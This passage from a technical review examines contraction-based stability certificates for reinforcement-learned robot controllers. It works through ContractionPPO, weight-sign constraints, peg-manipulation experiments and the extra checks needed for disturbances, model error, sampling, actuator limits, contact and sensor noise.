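The learned metric clearly helps on the car and the planar rotorcraft, but on the other two systems the intervals overlap. The advantage over Sun, Jha and Fan's method grows when the plant model is built from only 10,000 samples near the reference trajectories. On the car, their method's error then rises to 10.8, compared with 1.47 for the policy trained by reinforcement learning.

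Cho and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot with 23 states, each from five starting positions along one test path. Their policy tracked best on all three. On the drone, every method had large errors, and the two other methods often left the safety zone early.

In simulation, these tests come close to measuring contraction directly. The policy outputs the reference command whenever the robot is on the reference, so the reference is a trajectory of the closed loop and the tracking error is a distance between two trajectories. But the accumulated error combines convergence rate and overshoot in one number, and the tests only compare trajectories with the reference, not with each other.

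### What "certified" means in ContractionPPO

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) describes its legged-robot controllers as certified. The method adds a penalty to PPO that is positive whenever V = eᵀMe shrinks too slowly, where e is the difference between the robot's state and a target. The penalty covers only the states the robot visits in simulation and, at each one, only the direction of e, whereas the contraction inequality covers every direction. The target also includes the joint angles that the policy commands, so two runs can converge to their own targets without converging to each other.

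The certificate therefore depends on a theorem that is supposed to cover the states between samples. The theorem assumes a forward invariant region and upper bounds on the plant's dynamics, the policy's Jacobian and the metric's gradient. Under the theorem, the loop is incrementally exponentially stable if a sum formed from these bounds is less than the target rate α.

The printed condition has the wrong sign on α, which should be added because the matrix that must be negative is dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM + αM. For the loop dx/dt = x − x³ on the region from −2 to 2, with M = 1 and no control, the bounds sum to 22. The printed condition therefore certifies the loop for any α above 22, even though the loop has two stable equilibria. With the correct sign, every term is nonnegative, so the total can never be negative and the theorem cannot certify any loop. Zinage and colleagues also give no numerical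 values for the bounds.

Their test results are strong, though inconsistently reported. They trained a four-legged robot to do a handstand on a moving platform without leaving a circle of radius 0.8 metres. The failure rates in their results table, which cover 2,500 episodes per method, differ from those in their text:

| Method | Failures, results table | Failures, text |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0% | 10% |
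| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 20% | 38% |
| Ordinary PPO | 99% | 89% |
| TumblerNet | 100% | 100% |
| ContractionPPO with M = I | 100% | not given |

ContractionPPO has the lowest failure rate in both versions. The failure with M = I is weak evidence against constant metrics in general, because the state contains positions and velocities. The unit mass example showed that no policy can satisfy the inequality for such a system with the identity metric.

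In hardware tests, the robot also stayed inside the circle in winds of 4.8 to 9.6 metres per second, which were not part of its training. This is good evidence of robustness, but a robot can stay inside a circle without its trajectories converging.

### Contraction built into the weights

A penalty is unnecessary if every value of the trainable parameters satisfies the inequality. For example, the plant dx/dt = −x + u can use the policy u = w tanh x with w = 1 − β − exp(θ), where θ is trainable and β is a constant between 0 and 1. For every θ, the policy's slope stays below 1 − β, so the loop contracts at rate β or faster.

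Larger networks need a matrix inequality. Yin, De Persis and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis*, apply one to a model that they have already trained. The plant is dx/dt = f(x) + gu with f unknown, and they fit f by a linear part plus a tanh network, Ax + W₂tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Suppose that two states differ by δ, that their hidden-layer outputs differ by η, and that the tanh slopes lie between s₁ and s₂. Then

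(η − s₁W₁δ)ᵀ(η − s₂W₁δ) ≤ 0.

The contraction inequality only has to hold for pairs (δ, η) that satisfy this constraint. For a constant metric P, it is enough that

[[AᵀP + PA + γP − 2s₁s₂W₁ᵀW₁, PW₂ + (s₁ + s₂)W₁ᵀ], [W₂ᵀP + (s₁ + s₂)W₁, −2I]] ⪯ 0.

The certified rate is γ/2. This single inequality covers every pair of states in the region, which Yin and colleagues assume is forward invariant. In simple cases, the certified rate is exact. For dx/dt = −2x + tanh x, with P = 1 and slopes between 0 and 1, the inequality holds for γ up to 2. This certifies a rate of 1, which is also the loop's slowest local rate.

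If the model fails the test, Yin and colleagues add a controller with two parts. The first is a network that reuses the model's hidden layers to cancel as much of the nonlinearity as the commands can affect. The second is a linear feedback gain, which they compute with a convex solver so that the matrix inequality holds.

The theorem establishes contraction for the model. For the real plant, it guarantees only that the state ends up within a certain radius of an equilibrium, and this radius is proportional to the largest model error. Two trajectories of the real plant may stay apart within that radius. For example, the model dx/dt = −x contracts at rate 1 and differs by at most 0.02 from the earlier loop dx/dt = −x + 0.02 tanh(100x). The theorem's radius is 0.04, and the loop has two stable equilibria 0.038 apart, so trajectories that settle at different equilibria stay apart.

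The matrix inequality is sound, but the numbers in their two simulated examples do not support the small radii they report. The first example is a frictionless pendulum, with the angle and speed each between −2 and 2. The printed weights are so small that the model is almost linear. At an angle of 2 radians, it predicts an acceleration of −3.53, whereas the pendulum's is −1.78. This error of 1.75 is more than 700 times the stated maximum of 0.0023. The second example, a path-following vehicle, has a reported radius of 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which implies a convergence rate of about 10¹⁴. With the printed gains, the linear part of the closed loop has eigenvalues with real part −0.84, so even the stated model error requires a radius of at least 0.02.

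Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, build contraction into recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into their inputs. They derive a formula that turns unconstrained parameters into weights satisfying their matrix inequality for contraction, so gradient descent can adjust the parameters without violating it. They tested these networks on image classification. For control, they give matrix inequalities for designing feedback and observers when a recurrent network models the plant.

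An observer estimates states that the robot cannot measure. Gokhale and colleagues prove that a designer can develop the controller and the observer separately. The combined loop has a globally exponentially stable equilibrium if the plant contracts under feedback from the true state, the observer also contracts, and both meet some regularity conditions. The combined loop need not contract, so the guarantee is ordinary rather than incremental exponential stability.

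### The weight-sign rule

Song and colleagues restrict the network's weights much more simply. For a stable plant, their slope theorem reduces to pᵢbᵢ < 0 and qᵢbᵢ < 0 in each dimension, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the slopes of that dimension's network and bᵢ is the gain from its auxiliary command to the state.

For a tanh network, the signs of the weights can enforce these conditions. By the chain rule, each slope is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights and tanh slopes along it. Tanh slopes are always positive, so if every weight is positive, every term in the sum is positive, and so are pᵢ and qᵢ. When bᵢ is positive, the controller multiplies the network's output by −1. The usual training algorithm needs no other change.

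The slope theorem has the flaws shown earlier, and the simplified conditions also drop its margin α. The plant's own stability, λᵢ < 0, supplies the margin for pᵢbᵢ + λᵢ, but nothing keeps qᵢbᵢ away from zero. A saturated tanh unit has a slope near zero (0.0099 at an input of 3 and 0.00018 at 5). Slopes multiply along a path through the network, so three tanh layers with inputs of 3 give a factor of about one in a million.

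For example, the controller u = −tanh(y + w) obeys the sign rule, but its loop with dy/dt = −2y + u and dw/dt = y is not incrementally exponentially stable on the whole state space. When w is large, u is almost exactly −1, so y settles near −0.5 and w falls by half a unit per unit of time. Two trajectories that start with y = −0.5 at w = 100 and w = 101 therefore stay about 1 apart for nearly 200 time units, and starting at larger w prolongs this without limit. The margin returns on a region that keeps the inputs of the tanh units bounded.

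The sign rule also makes each network monotone, so a larger error or accumulated error always moves the auxiliary command in the same direction. This excludes policies that must sometimes push away from the goal, such as swinging a pendulum back and forth to bring it upright with a weak motor. It also excludes some policies that make the closed loop contract. For dx/dt = −x + u, any policy u(x) with a constant slope below 1 gives a contracting loop, but the rule allows only negative slopes.

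### Peg touching

In their companion study, Song and colleagues trained policies to press a simulated peg against a surface at a chosen position with a chosen force. Between trials, the surface's stiffness varied from 1 to 31 and its shape varied slightly. The controller issued 500 commands per second. Both the ordinary and the constrained policies used PPO and received the accumulated error as an input. Adding this input alone had improved the ordinary policy's return (total reward) from about −1,000 to −100.

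The range of stiffness makes the task harder. Suppose the force command is the force error times a gain k. With one straight step per sample and the peg's time constant of 0.01 seconds, the force error shrinks only if k times the stiffness is below 9. So k must be below 9 on the softest surface and below 0.29 on the stiffest. A high gain can therefore cause oscillation on stiff surfaces, and the sign rule alone does not prevent this because it sets no upper limit on the gain.

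Song and colleagues tested 8,000 trajectories every 1,000 training episodes, from episode 4,000 to episode 9,000. Each test lasted 16 seconds, twice as long as a training trajectory, and the final error was the average over the last five steps. For the ordinary policies, the share of trajectories with a final error above 0.2 rose from 0.06% at episode 5,000 to 0.14% at episode 6,000 and 0.85% at episode 9,000. Most of those with errors above 0.4 were oscillating, and many of the rest were drifting.

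The constrained policies had no large errors throughout, using a threshold of 0.4. At that threshold, the ordinary policies' share of large errors at episode 9,000 was below 0.5%, which is the fair comparison rather than 0.85%. Zero large errors in 8,000 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04%.

The difference was larger when the physical conditions changed. Song and colleagues took the policies from episode 5,000 and shifted the peg's time constants and the surface shape by up to 50%, and the stiffness by up to 100%, while the constraints still used the original values. Most of the ordinary policy's trajectories missed the required accuracy, with force errors of up to about 2.5 and position errors of up to 0.25. Only 8 of the constrained policy's 8,000 trajectories (0.1%, not the 0.01% given in the paper) exceeded the accuracy limits, with force errors of about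 0.14.

A third test enlarged the networks from three layers of 32 units to three layers of 512. At 256 units per layer, the ordinary policy's training collapsed after reaching a good return, while the constrained policy still learned. At 512, the constrained policy's training also became unstable, but it recovered when the value network, which predicts future reward during training, went back to 32 units per layer. The ordinary policy still failed with the smaller value network.

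Song and colleagues conclude that the ordinary policies overfit to unstable control. Monotone networks may also overfit less because they are less flexible, whether or not the loop contracts. Comparing the constrained policy with one under a different restriction of similar strength would help separate these explanations. Song and colleagues also note that a simple linear feedback law, with a gain inside the stable range, reaches the goal without error, oscillation or drift. The task therefore shows a weakness of reward-driven training more than a need for a neural controller.

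### Peg maze and peg push

The other two tasks used a simulated Franka Panda arm. A learned planner set intermediate targets, and a faster learned policy, constrained by the sign rule, moved the peg towards them. An underlying controller gave the peg simple, stable dynamics, so the rule only required positive weights.

In the peg maze, the arm had to move a peg past fixed obstacles to a goal. Song and colleagues compared their method with HIRO, an established algorithm that also combines a planner and a tracking policy. Both found the path reliably, after about 1 million training steps for the constrained method and 2 million for HIRO. Contact forces, pooled over policies from six stages of training, differed sharply:

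| Share of steps | Constrained method | HIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force below 1 newton | 99.93% | 65.88% |
| No contact at all | 64.24% | 6.22% |

The constraint is only one of several possible causes. HIRO planned joint angles, whereas the constrained method planned the peg's position, which Song and colleagues acknowledge is easier. The underlying controllers also differed, and HIRO had a restriction of its own that forced its tracking commands to match the sign of the error.

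Peg push tests the constraint better because one of the rival methods had the same two-level structure but no constraint. The arm had to slide open a lid, insert a peg of radio 0.8 millimetres into a slot 4 millimetres wide, push aside an obstacle and reach a hidden target. Song and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds. Two of the five constrained runs had converged after 3 million steps, and the average return varied widely until about 6 million. The other methods failed. The two-level method without the constraint learned unstable movements that passed by the goal. Two methods that combined a learned planner with a fixed conventional controller moved stably but had not found the whole path after 12 million steps.

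This suggests that a stable tracking policy makes exploration easier for the planner, though the evidence comes from only five seeds. Song and colleagues also saw the peg sink into solid surfaces in the simulator, and they ask whether the soft contact model made the task much easier.

The robot behaved better under the constraints in all three peg tasks, but none of the tests measured convergence between trajectories. Final error, contact force and return can improve even in a loop that is not incrementally exponentially stable. A direct test would start two copies of the robot in different states with the same goal, surface and physical parameters, and record the logarithm of the distance between their states over time. Repeating this for many pairs would give estimates of β and C.

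### The cost in performance

Requiring a contraction rate does not worsen performance if the best policy already achieves that rate. For the plant dx/dt = −x + u, suppose the aim is to minimise the integral of x² + u². The best linear policy is u = −0.41x, which gives a rate of 1.41, so requiring any rate up to 1.41 leaves the minimum integral unchanged. Requiring a rate of 2 raises it by 21%, and requiring a rate of 3 doubles it.

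Song and colleagues list loss of optimality as a limitation of their method, because it fixes how the system's dimensions interact and how the controller combines its signals. This loss did not appear in the peg-touching task, where the constrained policies reached a return of about −70, compared with −100 for the ordinary ones. The restriction matters more in tasks where the best route to the goal first leads away from it. Song and colleagues say a separate planner can compensate in these tasks. A monotone tracking policy cannot steer around an obstacle by itself, but it can follow a series of targets that lead around it.

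The reply is reasonable for choosing routes but less so for fast reactions. In peg push, the planner issued 2.5 targets per second while the tracking policy issued 50 commands per second, so the planner could not correct for anything that happened in the 0.4 seconds between targets.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the whole robot if the planner reads the robot's state. The tracker dx/dt = −(x − r) contracts at rate 1 for any target signal r that is the same for all trajectories. But if the planner sets r = 1 when x is positive and r = −1 when x is negative, two copies that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end up 2 apart. The planners in the peg tasks were learned policies that chose targets from the robot's state, so a guarantee for the complete system would need a contraction test that includes the planner.

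## From a certified inequality to a claim about the running system

A certificate proves that the contraction inequality holds for certain equations on a certain set of states. A real robot may leave that set, wind may push it, and its mass may differ from the model's. Its commands arrive in steps and have limits, and its sensor readings contain errors. Each of these needs its own check, and most checks reuse the certificate's rate, metric and spare margin.

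The unit mass from the section on interval bounds is small enough to take through every check. Its position p and speed v obey dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, and its policy is

u = −4 tanh((p + v)/2) + tanh((p − v)/2).

With the constant metric M = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], the inequality holds at rate 0.5 when p and v both lie between −0.4 and 0.4. The overshoot is 2.62.

### Keeping trajectories and paths in the region

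As Preciado notes, the exponential bound needs the whole moving path between two trajectories to stay in the region, and not just its ends. The following loop shows what can go wrong otherwise:

dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₁³, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 1 − x₁².

On the box |x₁| ≤ 1.05, |x₂| ≤ 0.1, the metric M = exp(−6x₂)·diag(100, 1) satisfies the contraction inequality with β = 0.38. Yet the loop has stable equilibria at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), both inside the box, so two trajectories that start there stay at distance 2 forever. The trajectory from their midpoint, (0, 0), where x₂ rises at speed 1, leaves through the top of the box after about 0.1 time units. The metric satisfies the inequality because it shrinks as x₂ rises, which offsets the growth of displacements near x₁ = 0 for the short time that states spend there.

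This cannot happen with a constant metric on a convex region. Bullo and colleagues note that on a convex region the velocities at two states differ by J̄e, where e is the gap between the states and J̄ is a weighted average of Jacobians from the region. For a constant M this gives

d(eᵀMe)/dt = 2eᵀMJ̄e ≤ −2β eᵀMe.

With a constant metric, the argument uses a new straight segment between the two trajectories at every moment. If the region is convex, the segment lies in it whenever both ends do, so it is enough that both trajectories stay inside. With a varying metric, the shortest paths are curved and may leave the region, so the path must be checked separately. A convex forward invariant region is sufficient for either kind of metric, because a straight segment that starts inside stays inside as its points move with the system.

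To prove that a box is forward invariant, an engineer checks that no velocity on any face points outwards. A box of positions and speeds always fails this check. For example, on the face p = 0.4 of the unit mass's box, every state with positive speed is moving out. The quadrotor's certified region is also such a box, so no policy could make it forward invariant. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not claim invariance and leave it to future work. They simulated the quadrotor following a knot-shaped path from 100 random starting states in the box, and some trajectories left the box and then came back. Their return is encouraging, but the certificate does not cover the time they spent outside.

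Contraction can supply a region with a better shape. If an autonomous loop has an equilibrium x* and a constant metric, the distance to x* shrinks, so any set (x − x*)ᵀM(x − x*) ≤ r² that fits inside a certified region is forward invariant. It is also convex. For the unit mass, the largest such set in the box is the ellipse

2p² + 2pv + v² ≤ 0.08,

which has r = 0.283 and covers 39% of the box's area. The guarantee for pairs of trajectories should name the ellipse and not the box. For the two-generator model, Preciado instead uses invariant regions bounded by a level of the system's energy.

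In tracking tasks, a tube around the planned trajectory replaces the ellipse. Harapanahalli and colleagues use the controller u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′, where x′ and u′ are the planned state and command. They prove that if every state within metric distance R of x′(t) lies in the contraction region at all times, any trajectory that starts within R of the planned one converges to it at rate β.

The added signal u′ − π(x′) changes how the state moves and therefore dM/dt, so the theorem also restricts the metric. The quadrotor's commands act directly only on thrust and angles, so a metric that depends only on position and velocity satisfies the restriction.

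Computing a tube exactly requires a search for shortest paths, so the paper also gives a simpler test. If a Euclidean ball of radius r around the plan always fits in the region, the guarantee covers initial states within r√(m₁/m₂) of the plan's initial state. For the quadrotor hovering level in the middle of its region, the narrowest limits are those on roll and pitch, at 22.5 degrees (0.393 radians). Its metric lies between I and 50I, so the test covers initial states within 0.393/√50 = 0.056 of hover. In SI units, that is 5.6 centimetres of position error or 3.2 degrees of tilt, in a region 20 metres wide. The true tube may be much larger, but showing this requires the metric itself, not just its bounds.

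### Disturbances

Let R be the distance between two trajectories, measured along the shortest path in the metric, and let an extra velocity of size at most D act on one of them. Over a short time dt, contraction alone reduces R by at least βR dt. The disturbance then moves one end of the path by at most D dt, which is at most √m₂·D dt in the metric. By the triangle inequality,

dR/dt ≤ −βR + √m₂·D.

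Tsukamoto gives the lemma that solves such inequalities:

R(t) ≤ R(0)·exp(−βt) + (√m₂·D/β)(1 − exp(−βt)).

The Euclidean distance is at most R/√m₁, so in the long run it is at most

(D/β)√(m₂/m₁).

If separate disturbances act on both trajectories, as on two real robots, D becomes 2D.

The derivation assumes that the trajectories and the path stay in the region, and the same inequality can prove that they do. If √m₂·D ≤ βr, R cannot grow when it equals the tube's radius r, so disturbances within this bound never push the state out of the tube.

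With the quadrotor's rate of 0.1 and overshoot of √50 (about 7.1), the bound takes 20 seconds to fall below the initial distance and 66 seconds to reach 1% of it. The long-run error is at most 71 times D. The hovering drone is guaranteed to stay in the tube only if D is at most 0.0056, which as an acceleration is 0.06% of gravity. A stronger gust may push the drone out of the region where the bound applies. These are worst cases calculated from three constants, not predictions of how far a real gust would move the drone.

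The bound is often loose because m₁ and m₂ ignore direction. Take the loop from the section on transformation layers, with a push d on its first state:

dy/dt = −3y − 20w + d, dw/dt = y.

Its metric M = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 20]] has rate 1.5 and overshoot 4.8, so the general formula gives a bound of 3.2D on the long-run deviation. But a push on y has length D in this metric, compared with the 4.5D used in the formula. Using the smaller length and converting R back to a bound on y alone gives 0.71D. The true worst case for y, calculated from the loop's impulse response, is 0.43D. Anyone who has M can calculate the tighter bound, which is another reason to publish M.

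Song and colleagues apply the disturbance bound to the state and the command together, so a disturbance d appears in both. In the command, it is multiplied by T_a(∂π/∂z)T_y, so a policy that reacts strongly has a looser bound in these coordinates. The exact coordinates (y, w) avoid this second term.

### Errors in the model

Treating model error as a disturbance shows only that the real robot stays near the model's trajectory. Proving that the robot's real trajectories converge to one another requires the contraction inequality to hold for its real dynamics.

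Preciado derives how much error a certificate can absorb. Let the true loop be dx/dt = f(x) + e(x), where the model error e has size at most δ₀ and its Jacobian E has norm at most δ₁. Let C be the contraction matrix of the model, dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM + 2βM. The error changes the state's velocity and the loop's Jacobian, so the true contraction matrix is

C + Σₖ (∂M/∂xₖ)eₖ + ME + EᵀM.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over k has norm at most μ₁δ₀, where μ₁ is the largest value of √(Σₖ|∂M/∂xₖ|²) on the region. The last two terms add at most 2m₂δ₁. If the model passed with margin η, meaning that C ⪯ −ηI, the true loop satisfies the inequality whenever

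η > μ₁δ₀ + 2m₂δ₁.

Any margin left over raises the certified rate, as it did for an exact model.

Preciado applied this to the system dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁², using a learned metric with η = 0.0386, m₂ = 5.94 and μ₁ = 1.87. For a quadratic error term, the model's velocity can be wrong by at most about 0.003 under this budget, on a square where speeds reach 6.3. The derivative term accounts for 85% of the budget. The bound is conservative, since sampled states showed no violation even with an error four times as large.

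A lower target rate allows a larger tolerance. The constant metric diag(12, 1) for the same system has μ₁ = 0, so only δ₁ matters. The largest allowable δ₁ is 0.0034 at rate 0.4 and 0.043 at rate 0.1, about twelve times as much.

Measurements usually bound the size of the model error, δ₀, but not its slope, δ₁, which can be large even when the error is small. In the earlier example dx/dt = −x + 0.02 tanh(100x), the error of the model dx/dt = −x is at most 0.02, but its slope at zero is 2. The model's margin is 1, so with M = 1 and a target rate of 0.5, δ₁ must be below 0.5 to meet the budget. The error's slope exceeds that limit, and the true loop has two stable equilibria despite the small fitting error.

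Further knowledge about the plant can supply the missing δ₁. Preciado suggests either bounding the Jacobians of the true plant and the fitted model separately, which gives a conservative δ₁ as their sum, or using a statistical bound on the derivative error, stated with its confidence level. A limit on the error's curvature also gives a δ₁. In one dimension, if the error's slope changes by at most K per unit of x, an error with slope δ₁ must change by at least δ₁²/(2K) before its slope can fall to zero. Since the error can change by at most 2δ₀, δ₁ is at most 2√(Kδ₀), provided the region is wide enough to contain that change. In the tanh example K is 154, so the error would have to stay below 0.0004 everywhere to guarantee a δ₁ below 0.5.

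Norm bounds are much stricter than necessary when the error has a known form. Suppose the unit mass actually has mass m, so dv/dt = u/m. With the certificate's margin of 0.268 on the box, the budget allows m to exceed 1 by less than 2%. Substituting dv/dt = u/m into the contraction inequality shows that the inequality holds at the same rate for every m from 0.28 to 1.19. An interval check can do this automatically by treating the mass as another interval.

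Song and colleagues' condition for model errors requires the real system to contract at least as strongly as the model in every direction. A plant that contracts at rate 0.9 when the model predicts 1 fails this condition, even if 0.9 is more than enough. Approximations in the Jacobian also count as model error. For the peg pressing on a surface of height g(x), they replace the derivative g′(x) with g(x)/x in one entry of the plant's Jacobian, which changes that entry by up to 52 on the stiffest surface. For comparison, the plant's decay rates are 23 and 100.

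### Sampling and delay

A digital controller reads the state, computes a command and holds it until the next sample. The peg's vertical position z obeys 0.01 dz/dt = −z + u, and the controller takes 500 samples per second, or one every 0.002 seconds. If the policy has slope s, the Jacobian of the continuous loop is −100 + 100s. Under the straight-step limit of Song and colleagues, the Jacobian must lie between −2/0.002 = −1,000 and 0, so s must be between −9 and 1.

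The plant is simple enough to solve exactly between samples. A held command gives

z(next) = 0.819 z + 0.181 u,

so the true lower limit on s is −10.0, and the straight-step limit is slightly cautious. Both limits depend on the plant's time constant, which Song and colleagues varied by up to 50% in their tests. If it falls to 0.005 seconds, the exact lower limit rises to −5.1. A policy with slope −6 is then stable on the nominal peg, but on the faster one it multiplies the gap by −1.3 at every sample.

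Delay narrows the range further. If the policy needs one full sample period to compute its command, each command depends on the previous reading, and the lower limit for the nominal peg becomes −5.5. Recomputing the transformation layers at every step adds computing time, which Song and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

For more general plants, Bullo and colleagues compute a maximum sampling period from the loop's contraction rate and a few Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the plant and the policy can change with their inputs. For the peg with slope −5, their formula gives 2.2 milliseconds, while the exact limit is 4.1 milliseconds. The theorem also covers controllers that solve an optimisation problem online and stop after a few iterations. However, it proves only exponential stability of the equilibrium, which is weaker than incremental exponential stability.

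An incremental claim needs a contraction test on the sampled loop itself. Let A be the Jacobian of the map from one sample to the next. The test is AᵀMA ⪯ ρ²M at every state in the region, with ρ below 1. For the unit mass with sampling period h, the map is exactly

p(next) = p + hv + h²u/2, v(next) = v + hu.

At 10 samples per second, ρ is 0.938 on the certified box, which corresponds to a rate of 0.64 per second, so the claimed rate of 0.5 per second still holds under sampling. Accounting for delay would require another calculation that includes the last command as an additional state.

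### Actuator limits

When a command reaches its limit, it stops changing with the state, and its row of the policy's Jacobian becomes zero. For example, the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u has a closed-loop Jacobian of −2 under the policy u = −3x. If the motor can supply only commands between −1 and 1, the closed-loop Jacobian is −2 for |x| < 1/3 and +1 for |x| > 1/3. If |x| > 1, the state diverges because even the motor's largest command is too small to cancel the x term.

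One remedy is to build the actuator limit into the policy before running the check, as Davydov did by ending the pendulum's policy with a scaled tanh. The other is to bound the command over the invariant region and show that it never reaches the limit. On the unit mass's ellipse, the command never exceeds 0.77, so a motor that can deliver this much never saturates unless disturbances or sensor errors push the command higher. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave the quadrotor's bounded inputs to future work.

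### Contact and switching

The peg-touching task follows different equations in contact and in free space. In contact, the force depends on the peg's height. In free space, the force is zero at every height, so the difference between two pegs' accumulated force errors stays constant until contact. The Jacobian is singular in free space, and no constant metric gives a positive rate. Song and colleagues derive their constraints from the contact equations, so a claim based on them should begin at contact or include a limit on the time the peg spends in free space.

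The effect of a switch depends on whether the state's velocity jumps. The contact force from a soft surface grows gradually from zero, so the velocity is continuous and only its derivatives jump. A displacement then crosses the boundary unchanged, and the usual proof works if one continuous metric satisfies the inequality with the Jacobians on both sides. The same applies to the kinks in a ReLU policy.

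If the velocity jumps from f₋ to f₊ at a surface with normal n, the displacement jumps as well:

δx(after) = [I + (f₊ − f₋)nᵀ/(nᵀf₋)] δx(before).

The second term arises because one of the two neighbouring trajectories crosses first and moves at the new velocity while the other still moves at the old one. The bracket is called the saltation matrix. *On infinitesimal contraction analysis for hybrid systems* (2018) proves that its norm is at least 1 if the state does not jump or only shifts by a fixed amount. In the Euclidean case, the norm equals 1 only if the velocity jump is perpendicular to the surface and does not speed up the crossing. For example, when carts pass from a zone where they travel at speed 1 into one where they travel at speed 2, the gap between them doubles.

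Trajectories can still converge even if a switch widens the gap between them. *Generalizing infinitesimal contraction analysis to hybrid systems* (2018) considers a planar system that spirals towards the origin, with different equations in the left and right half-planes. Suppose that the gap decays at rate 0.1 in both halves, and that the state turns at 1 radian per unit time on the left and 3 on the right. Entering the right half then triples the component of the gap perpendicular to the boundary, and leaving it divides that component by three. The trajectories still converge at rate 0.1, but with an overshoot of about 3 instead of 1.

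The same paper also lets the state jump at the boundary by scaling its second coordinate. Suppose both halves turn at 1 radian per unit time and each crossing multiplies this coordinate by 1.5. The state then shrinks to 0.73 of its size during each half turn and grows by a factor of 1.5 at the crossing. The net factor is 1.10, so the loop diverges even though both halves contract. In general, if each switch lengthens gaps by at most a factor K in the metric and switches are at least T apart, the certified rate falls from β to β − ln(K)/T. Here β = 0.1, K = 1.5 and T = π, so the rate is 0.1 − 0.129 = −0.029.

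Hard impacts conflict with the definition. Suppose two identical arms hit a rigid table at 1 metre per second and rebound at 0.5. After the first has bounced and before the second has landed, their velocities differ by 1.5 metres per second, however close together they started, so no single C satisfies the bound for all starting distances. A guarantee that covers such impacts has to use a distance that treats the states just before and just after an impact as the same point.

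### Errors in what the policy observes

Suppose the policy receives x + ν instead of x, where the error ν has size at most ε. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, its command changes by at most Lε. If a unit of command changes the state's velocity by at most b, the error acts as a disturbance with

D = bLε,

and the long-run deviation is at most (bLε/β)√(m₂/m₁). The cause of the error does not matter, so the bound covers sensor noise and an attacker who alters the readings by up to ε. It covers delay too, since a reading that is 0.02 seconds old on a joint turning at 1 radian per second is wrong by 0.02 radians.

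For the unit mass, b is 1 and L is 2.92. A push on v has the same length in the metric as in ordinary units, so the condition for staying in the ellipse is

D + 2.92ε ≤ 0.5 × 0.283 = 0.141,

where D is now the size of any outside push. Without a push, the loop tolerates sensor errors of up to 0.048 in position and speed combined. The corrected command can then reach 0.91 instead of 0.77, so the motor needs that much more range.

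A network can be built to have a small Lipschitz constant L. Bullo and colleagues describe networks whose parameters guarantee a chosen Lipschitz constant throughout training, and they cite policies of this kind that were significantly more robust in the Atari game Pong. For camera images, the choice of norm for ε matters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one grey level out of 255 is barely visible, but the change has a Euclidean norm of 0.33.

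The bound no longer applies if the error exceeds ε, for example when an attacker replaces the whole camera image, or if the disturbance pushes the state out of the certified region. It can also fail if the Lipschitz constant L was computed only on that region, because an altered reading may lie outside it. L has to hold on the region enlarged by ε in every direction.

Even within these limits, an attacker can destroy the incremental property. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = u, the policy is u = −x, and the attacker reports x − 0.02 tanh(100x) instead of x. The loop becomes dx/dt = −x + 0.02 tanh(100x), which has two stable equilibria. Every trajectory ends within 0.02 of the correct equilibrium, as the bound requires, but two trajectories may not converge to each other. For trajectories to keep converging, the error must be the same signal for both, or its derivative with respect to the state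 must be small enough to fit in the model-error budget.

### What a report of the guarantee should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the calculation and to tell which conditions the proof covers. Results from simulation or hardware, such as the quadrotor's return to its box, should appear separately from the proved claim. The table lists what to state, with the unit mass as an example.

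| Item | Entry for the unit mass |
|---|---|
| Plant, policy and units | dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, mass 1, with the two-neuron policy and its weights |
| Metric, rate and overshoot | M = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], β = 0.5, C = 2.62 |
| Method of proof and margin | Interval bounds on 16 boxes; the true margin is 0.268 |
| States covered, and why trajectories stay there | The ellipse 2p² + 2pv + v² ≤ 0.08, which is convex and forward invariant |
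| Sampling and delay | 10 samples per second, command held between samples, no delay |
| Actuator range | At least 0.91 in each direction |
| Disturbance D and sensor error ε | D + 2.92ε ≤ 0.141 |
| Long-run deviation from the undisturbed loop | At most 3.2(D + 2.92ε) in position and speed combined |
| Model error | In continuous time, the inequality holds for masses from 0.28 to 1.19; no other error covered |
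| Contact and switching | None covered |
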